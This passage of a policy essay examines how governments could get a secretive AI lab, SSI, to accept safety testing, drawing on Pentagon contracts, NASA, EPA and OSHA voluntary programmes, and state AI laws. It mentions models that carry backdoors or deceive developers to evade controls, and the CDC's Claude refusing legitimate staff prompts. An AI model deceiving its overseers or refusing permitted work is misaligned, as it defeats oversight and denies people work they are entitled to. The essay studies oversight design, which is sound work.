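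The Pentagon broke with Anthropic despite years of satisfactory tests. Michael warned in a memo of hidden biases and backdoors, but the government never explained why the Pentagon's own testing would miss them. This is close to patronage, because Anthropic's position depended more on its relations with senior officials than on what anyone had found in its models.

The Commerce Department's testing agreement was better protected, probably because a different department ran it and both sides still found it useful. Even so, several Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, and the NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear misuse, sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders affected any safety work.

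Despite the break, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, by April. If a model is good enough, the government may keep working with a lab it has publicly called a threat, and a lab that knows this has less reason to make concessions for a contract.

### Contracts for a lab with nothing to sell

SSI could not have competed for the seven agreements of spring 2026, because it has no model on offer. But governments also pay for research and for things that do not exist yet. The table shows four ways to do this. All four could lawfully include testing, because the lab would agree to the terms, but some suit testing better than others.

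| Arrangement | What SSI would be paid for | Testing it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | A study, for example of how to detect deception in models | Inspection of the work done under the contract; SSI's other models only if the contract adds them |
| Other transaction agreement | Research or a prototype, on terms negotiated outside most procurement rules | Regular tests of SSI's strongest internal model, if both sides agree |
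| Prize | Solving a problem that the government has set | Tests of the entry, but little afterwards |
| Advance purchase | A future system that meets an agreed standard | Tests at agreed stages and before payment |

Other transaction agreements are the most promising option. The Pentagon used one for OpenAI's 2025 award, and Congress created them partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The testing terms should still relate to the work. An agency that pays for research on deception has good reason to ask whether SSI's own models deceive people, but it would have a harder time justifying a demand to see everything the lab does.

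In an advance purchase, the government promises to buy a product if the supplier manages to make it. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine, provided that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it. A similar promise might appeal to SSI, which intends to make only one product. However, the FDA knew how to run a vaccine trial, whereas nobody yet has a test that could show whether a superintelligence is safe. A promise worth billions could also push SSI and its rivals to work faster.

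Military contracts would have to be large to persuade a lab to accept testing, because the lab has to do the work it is paid for and only the profit counts towards B in the participation condition. In the earlier invented example, the lab would accept deep testing for a benefit of more than $10 million a year. At a 10% profit margin, that would require more than $100 million of work a year. Anthropic would have received $100 million a year if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million over two years. The work would also take researchers away from SSI's main project.

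It would be cheaper to pay only for the testing. The government could sign a contract with SSI for just the access, staff time and computing that the tests need. A little over $10 million a year would be enough for the lab in the example, and its researchers would not have to build anything for the armed forces. That is still slightly more than Congress gives the US testing centre each year, so the centre would need a bigger budget, or a richer agency would have to pay.

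### How NASA inspected what it bought

Government money has come with strong inspection rights in spaceflight. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to finish spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's engineers could follow the companies' work closely, and NASA had to certify each craft before regular flights began. NASA had used more flexible agreements in the early stages, but it switched to ordinary contracts for certification because the earlier agreements did not let it require companies to meet its safety standards. A government that wants to test AI models should likewise write its testing rights into the agreement before it pays.

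These rights mattered in 2024, when two astronauts flew to the station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner. Several thrusters failed on the way. Boeing was confident the craft could bring them home, but NASA was not and had Starliner return empty that September. The astronauts came back on a SpaceX craft the following March. NASA had spent years and billions of dollars to get a second supplier and wanted Starliner to succeed, but it refused to accept Boeing's judgement.

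NASA had another spacecraft to use, and everyone would have known if it had made the wrong decision. A buyer of secret AI might lack these advantages. NASA had been less cautious before the launch, when it let the astronauts fly even though engineers had already found a small helium leak. Its wish for a second supplier may have influenced that decision.

### When the buyer is also the examiner

A buyer has reason to test a product carefully, because it will suffer if the product fails. The Pentagon, for example, would want to know about a backdoor in a model that helps plan operations. But it mostly needs to find out whether the model does what its users want, and doing what users want can conflict with safety.

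In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The refusals hindered legitimate work at the CDC, but similar refusals could be a useful safeguard if a stranger asked about a dangerous disease. A testing body has to consider both effects, while a buyer may count every refusal against the model.

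The conflict is sharper when a model has dangerous abilities. If testers found that SSI's model could break into well-defended computer networks, the US testing centre would treat this as a risk, but the NSA might want to use the model. The NSA could then have reasons to keep the finding secret, get the model early and avoid anything that would make SSI stop work. SSI would have a reason to show off the ability instead of removing it.

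Having different departments buy and test the model would help, as it did with Anthropic. The buyer should pay for work SSI has completed even if the testers report something alarming, so that neither side loses money over an honest result. The testers should be able to stop the buyer from using the model until SSI has fixed a serious fault. This would not remove the conflict completely, since the president can give orders to both departments, as Trump did in February 2026.

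### Would SSI accept a military customer?

A military customer could put SSI under much the same pressure its founders wanted to avoid, with deadlines, users who want particular features and an annual budget to justify. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule would probably apply to any contract to supply a model, so SSI would have to give up control over how the armed forces used it, which would be hard to explain to its staff.

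Staff opinion matters a great deal at SSI, where five resignations would remove a tenth of the workforce. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which both supply the Pentagon, filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. SSI's researchers can easily find other jobs, and some may have joined to get away from military work.

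SSI would find a small research agreement easier to accept, especially one with a civilian agency on a subject it already studies. The agreement would give SSI a sponsor for security clearances and some experience working with officials, without tying its future to one customer. But SSI does not need the money, so it would probably sign only if the agreement also offered something investors cannot, such as help with vetting.

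SSI may not be able to avoid the Pentagon forever by refusing its contracts. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without its limits, and a future secretary might try the same with a powerful model that SSI had never offered for sale. It is uncertain whether the courts would allow this. If SSI thinks it likely, it might prefer to negotiate written limits on military use early, while the government still has little idea what SSI's models can do.

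## Lighter regulation for volunteers: two US programmes in pollution and workplace safety

A lab that does not want a military customer might still like fewer rules and inspections. American regulators have offered both to companies that volunteer to do more than the law requires. The offer costs taxpayers little, and a company can benefit from it without launching a product. Two programmes, one for pollution and one for workplace safety, ran long enough for auditors to check whether the volunteers deserved their rewards.

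### Performance Track

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 and called it its flagship voluntary programme. It admitted individual sites, such as a single factory, and 783 joined over the years. Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, list four conditions for entry:

- The site needed an environmental management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing the harm it did. From 2004 an independent auditor had to check it.
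- It needed a good legal record, with no environmental crimes in the past five years and no significant civil violations in the past three.
- It had to promise improvements that no law required, usually four over three years. Managers chose their own targets from categories such as water use and air emissions.
- It had to tell local people about its environmental work and respond to their concerns.

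In return, EPA praised members in public, let them use the programme's logo and arranged meetings with senior officials. It also made them a low priority for routine inspections, let them file some pollution reports less often, and let them keep hazardous waste on site for two or three times the normal period.

The legal benefits were small. Coglianese and Nash put the average saving at about $1,350 a year for each site, or roughly $560,000 for the 417 members at the start of 2007. EPA had about 28 staff working on the programme in 2006 and spent another $2.2 million on contracts and grants. It had also promised members low priority for inspections, but states carry out most environmental inspections, and by September 2006 only 15 had agreed to do the same. When EPA surveyed members that November, regulatory relief ranked last of twelve possible reasons for joining.

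EPA did not visit sites before admitting them. It made about 250 visits over the life of the programme, fewer than one for every three members, and otherwise relied on the members' own annual reports.

### What the members achieved

EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of 40 members for *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). Thirty had finished a three-year cycle, and only two of those had kept all their promises. EPA replied that it had encouraged ambitious targets, and that the 30 sites had met half of their 118 goals. This is a fair defence, since members would set easier targets if the programme punished every miss. On average, the sampled sites had improved by 16% on the measures they chose. But they reported only on those measures, so a factory could report saving water while its air pollution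 got worse.

The watchdog also compared the sample with other sites in the same industries. Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average and five released more. Inspectors had visited 35 of the 40 within five years. They had found no problems at 22, while the other 13 had a worse record than their industry on at least one measure. Two of the five sites without a recent inspection were chemical plants. One member outside the sample had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years. As of August 2006, EPA had not asked any member to leave because of violations.

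Most members were therefore better than average, but that does not show that the programme improved them. Suppose half the factories in an industry already cut their waste by 5% a year and the other half do nothing. If only the first half join, the agency can truthfully report that its members cut waste by 5% a year, even though the programme has changed nothing. Good performers have the most reason to join, because they gain the most from a programme that rewards good performance and need to change the least to qualify.

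To find out what set the members apart, Coglianese and Nash studied five pairs of similar sites, each with one member and one non-member, and surveyed about 180 sites that had applied and 490 that had not. Three-quarters of the applicants belonged to another voluntary programme, compared with 31% of the non-applicants. Applicants also cared more about government recognition and worried less about paperwork. Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts" and found no good evidence that they were the top performers EPA claimed. EPA helped pay for the research, which makes this unflattering conclusion more believable.

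Safe Superintelligence (SSI) seeks very little public attention. A scheme that mainly offers praise would attract labs that already publish reports on their models, but would probably not attract SSI, the lab that officials know least about.

EPA could have offered more, but Coglianese and Nash found that its more generous programmes tended to have fewer members. Officials who give a company a valuable privilege expect critics to ask whether the company deserved it, so they make entry harder. The table compares Performance Track with two other EPA programmes.

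| Programme | What a volunteer had to do | Main reward | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Write a letter promising to release less of certain toxic chemicals | A certificate | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | Complete a 29-page application and report every year | Recognition and minor legal relief | 547 sites at the end |
| Project XL | Negotiate an agreement with EPA and local groups | Exemption from almost any EPA rule | About 50 companies and other bodies |

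Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. Few companies would accept that, but low participation matters less in AI testing, where a government may need only a handful of labs to agree and so can offer each one a lot and ask for a lot in return.

Performance Track ended within months of a change of president. Lisa Jackson, President Obama's first head of EPA, closed it, having called it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value" before she took office. All members lost their benefits, including those that had kept every promise. A lab that agreed to safety testing in return for similar benefits would run the same risk at each election.

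### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The Labor Department's workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982, and EPA used them as a model. Members are exempt from routine inspections, but inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

OSHA checks applicants much more thoroughly than EPA did. Three to five people spend about four days at the site, interviewing staff and examining injury records. OSHA returns every three to five years to sites that reach the top level, Star. Applicants need a safety system that has worked for at least a year, no wilful violations in the past three years, and injury rates below their industry's average.

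The exemption itself is probably worth little to most members. OSHA carried out 17,170 planned inspections in the 2024 financial year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. The United States has more than eight million workplaces, so if OSHA chose among them at random, each would face a planned inspection about once in 500 years. The chance is higher in dangerous industries and in states where OSHA runs inspections itself.

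Membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, to 2,174 sites, partly because OSHA gave its regional offices targets for new members. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, identified 30 member sites where workers had died since 2003. The programme's files contained no record of how its staff had responded to any of these deaths. OSHA let 17 of the sites, including one with three separate fatal accidents, stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. Another site kept its Star status after a death that led inspectors to cite it for seven serious violations.

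Injury rates were unreliable too. In 2007, 12% of members had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. The rates members reported differed from those OSHA found on site in 35% of the cases GAO could compare. One site reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers. Some employees told GAO that managers used the entry rules to press them not to report injuries. A lab whose privileges depended on clean test results would have a similar reason to discourage its staff from talking to testers.

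Even so, members may well be safer than most workplaces. GAO counted 32 deaths in more than five years, and member sites employed over 885,000 people by 2008. Even if the workforce over the period was only half that, the rate was between one and two deaths a year per 100,000 workers, compared with four or five nationally. But OSHA admits only sites with low injury rates, so members would probably be safer even if membership did nothing. OSHA had never compared them with similar sites outside the programme. It commissioned a survey of members, but only 34% completed it and nobody checked their answers.

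In response to GAO's findings, OSHA ordered its regional offices to tighten their procedures (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) concluded that controls were still too weak to keep out sites that no longer qualified. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reports that about 13% of members had stayed in the programme despite high injury rates or safety citations, and that the rules allowed some to remain for up to six years. Coglianese and Nash report that from the programme's start to late 2013, OSHA asked only 22 sites to leave, while 979 left by choice.

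Another review, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *VPP Processes Need to be Improved* (2017), found that OSHA lacked complete information about contractors at member sites. It also found that regional officials had not mishandled a contract worker's death, because the worker had died somewhere the programme did not cover. An AI lab could similarly say that an incident fell outside its testing agreement if the agreement covered only certain models or buildings.

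In June 2026 OSHA rewrote the entry standards around seven elements of a good safety programme. It also created an "Elite" level for sites that have kept Star status for at least 15 years and meet other criteria, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026). Long membership is weaker evidence of safety because OSHA has been slow to remove bad members.

### How the threat of a law changes the bargain

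Factories that stayed out of Performance Track had no strong reason to fear stricter rules, because Congress had passed hardly any major environmental laws for years. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli explained why this matters in a 1998 paper, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

In their model, a regulator and a polluter bargain over how much pollution to cut. If they cannot agree, there is some probability, p, that legislators will impose a cut. The polluter accepts a voluntary deal only if:

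cost of the voluntary cut ≤ p × cost of the compulsory cut

Suppose a law would make a factory cut 100 tonnes of pollution at $100,000 a tonne, for a total of $10 million. If the factory can choose its own methods, each tonne costs $80,000. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing a deal costs the factory $5 million on average, so it would volunteer to cut up to 62.5 tonnes. A regulator who cares only about tonnes would want at least 50, the average cut it would get by waiting for the law. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

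| Chance of a law | Least the regulator would accept | Most the factory would offer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 tonnes | 112.5 tonnes |
| 50% | 50 tonnes | 62.5 tonnes |
| 10% | 10 tonnes | 12.5 tonnes |
| 0% | 0 tonnes | 0 tonnes |

Where the regulator and the factory settle within each range depends on who has more bargaining power. A voluntary deal can even achieve more than the law would if the threat is strong and the regulator bargains well. With no threat, the factory offers only what it would have done anyway, which is close to what Coglianese and Nash suspected of Performance Track's members.

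A subsidy can make up for a weak threat. If the government paid the factory $2 million to sign, the factory facing a 10% chance of a law would cut up to 37.5 tonnes instead of 12.5. Segerson and Miceli point out that the taxes funding the subsidy have their own costs. In the participation condition, the threat is pL and the subsidy is part of B, so a government that can't threaten SSI with a law has to offer a larger subsidy for the same depth of testing.

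### Capture, and penalties that rise in steps

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to each of a few companies but cost each member of the public only a few dollars, so the companies lobby hard and the public hardly notices. Economists call this regulatory capture, and it is a reason to distrust friendly deals between regulators and companies.

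OSHA's workplace safety programme relies on employees of member sites to help review applications and other members' annual self-evaluations. In a 2025 speech, OSHA called these employees the "backbone" of the programme. They know the work and save OSHA money, but they also have an interest in protecting the programme's reputation. Members have their own association, which recruits new sites and backed the 2026 rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026). None of this shows that a member has bought favourable treatment, but it does help explain why so few sites have had to leave.

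The same could happen in AI testing, because only a few hundred people can do it well and many of them have worked at the labs. A ban on hiring former lab staff would leave testing bodies unable to do their job. Keeping them out of decisions about a former employer would be more practical.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite defended cooperation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, but only with penalties behind it. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, which should settle most cases because companies know how severe the penalties at the top are. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to fines and criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

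They also worried that companies would capture the regulator. To prevent this, they proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to take a company to court. In workplace safety, the group could be a trade union. For a secretive AI lab, it might be an independent testing organisation that must protect the lab's secrets but can complain if officials ignore a serious finding.

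EPA and OSHA were both good at persuasion, the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. They could still fine members that broke the law, but they rarely expelled them from the programme, which should have been an easy intermediate step. With SSI, the government has almost nothing above persuasion. SSI has no product to recall and no licence to revoke, and Executive Order 14409 says that it authorises no licences. A law could add the missing steps, such as fines for hiding a model from testers, followed by a court order to stop training it.

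### What state AI laws ask of a lab with no revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most likely to affect SSI, which has its main office in Palo Alto. The law covers any "frontier developer" that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of any companies that control it. There is no sign that Nvidia or Alphabet controls SSI.

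| Duty under SB 53 | Large frontier developer | SSI, if it has passed 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use of models | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Publish a report with each new model it releases | Yes, including risk assessments | A basic report, but only if it releases something |
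| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff warn the authorities of catastrophic dangers | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel | Yes, but without the channel |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | Yes | No |

The state would learn most about a lab like SSI from the two duties on internal use, but neither applies to it. The duty to report incidents does cover events inside the lab. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report, so its protection for staff who speak up may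 be the most useful part of the law at SSI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit would be especially useful at a lab like SSI, which outsiders cannot observe, but SSI's revenue is too low for the law to require one. The company also has no known office or customers in either state.

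These thresholds protect start-ups, the opposite of what Stigler would expect if the rules were written to suit big companies. Most firms without revenue are small and harmless, and making each of them hire a compliance team would help big companies. But the legislators' measure of size fails for a company that sells nothing and that investors value at $32 billion.

Relief from these laws would therefore be worth almost nothing to SSI. The federal testing centre could not grant it anyway, because the states impose the duties. EPA had the same problem when it promised to reduce inspections that states controlled.

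### Other ways to measure a lab

Legislators could drop the revenue test and apply the heavier duties to everyone above the compute line. SSI could easily afford to cross it. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $175 million. That is roughly 2% of the approximately $8 billion SSI has reportedly raised, including Nvidia's investment in July 2026.

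A lab might not need to cross the computing threshold, though. If training techniques keep improving at their past rate, in two years a lab could match today's 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computing, for about $22 million, and stay well below the threshold. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more companies and universities whose models are far behind the best. SB 53 at least counts later training as well as the first run, so a lab cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

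A lab's total spending is harder to shrink than the cost of training each model, and may stay high even as that cost falls, because labs usually spend the savings on more experiments. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of $100 million in total computing costs for training frontier models, and no revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced this with the revenue threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also suggested regulating whole companies based on measures such as their yearly spending on AI research and development.

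Labs could also get around a spending test, because an investor could supply chips at a discount or pay for them itself. SSI's deal with Nvidia shows how closely investment and computing can be linked. The law would have to count computing at its market price, whoever paid. It would also need to exclude companies that spend heavily on narrow systems, such as models that only design drugs. Officials cannot see a private lab's accounts, so the law could require any lab that has raised more than, say, $1 billion to declare its spending each year. A rule that applied the heavier duties to any general-purpose developer that exceeds either the compute threshold or the spending threshold would be harder to avoid than either test alone.

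California has an early chance to consider this, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

A broader law would also strengthen voluntary bargains if it made testing compulsory but exempted labs that had already agreed to equally deep tests. In the earlier invented example, with a 10% chance of compulsory testing, the government had to offer benefits worth more than $10 million to get deep tests. With a 50% chance, anything over $2 million would be enough.

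The exemption would need stricter terms than EPA or OSHA enforced. Testers should examine the lab's strongest internal model before the exemption starts, and again on a fixed schedule. Like OSHA's inspectors, they should be able to return at once after a serious incident or a staff complaint. If the lab hid a model or refused to fix a serious fault, the exemption should end automatically, so that no official has to decide whether to expel a prized member.
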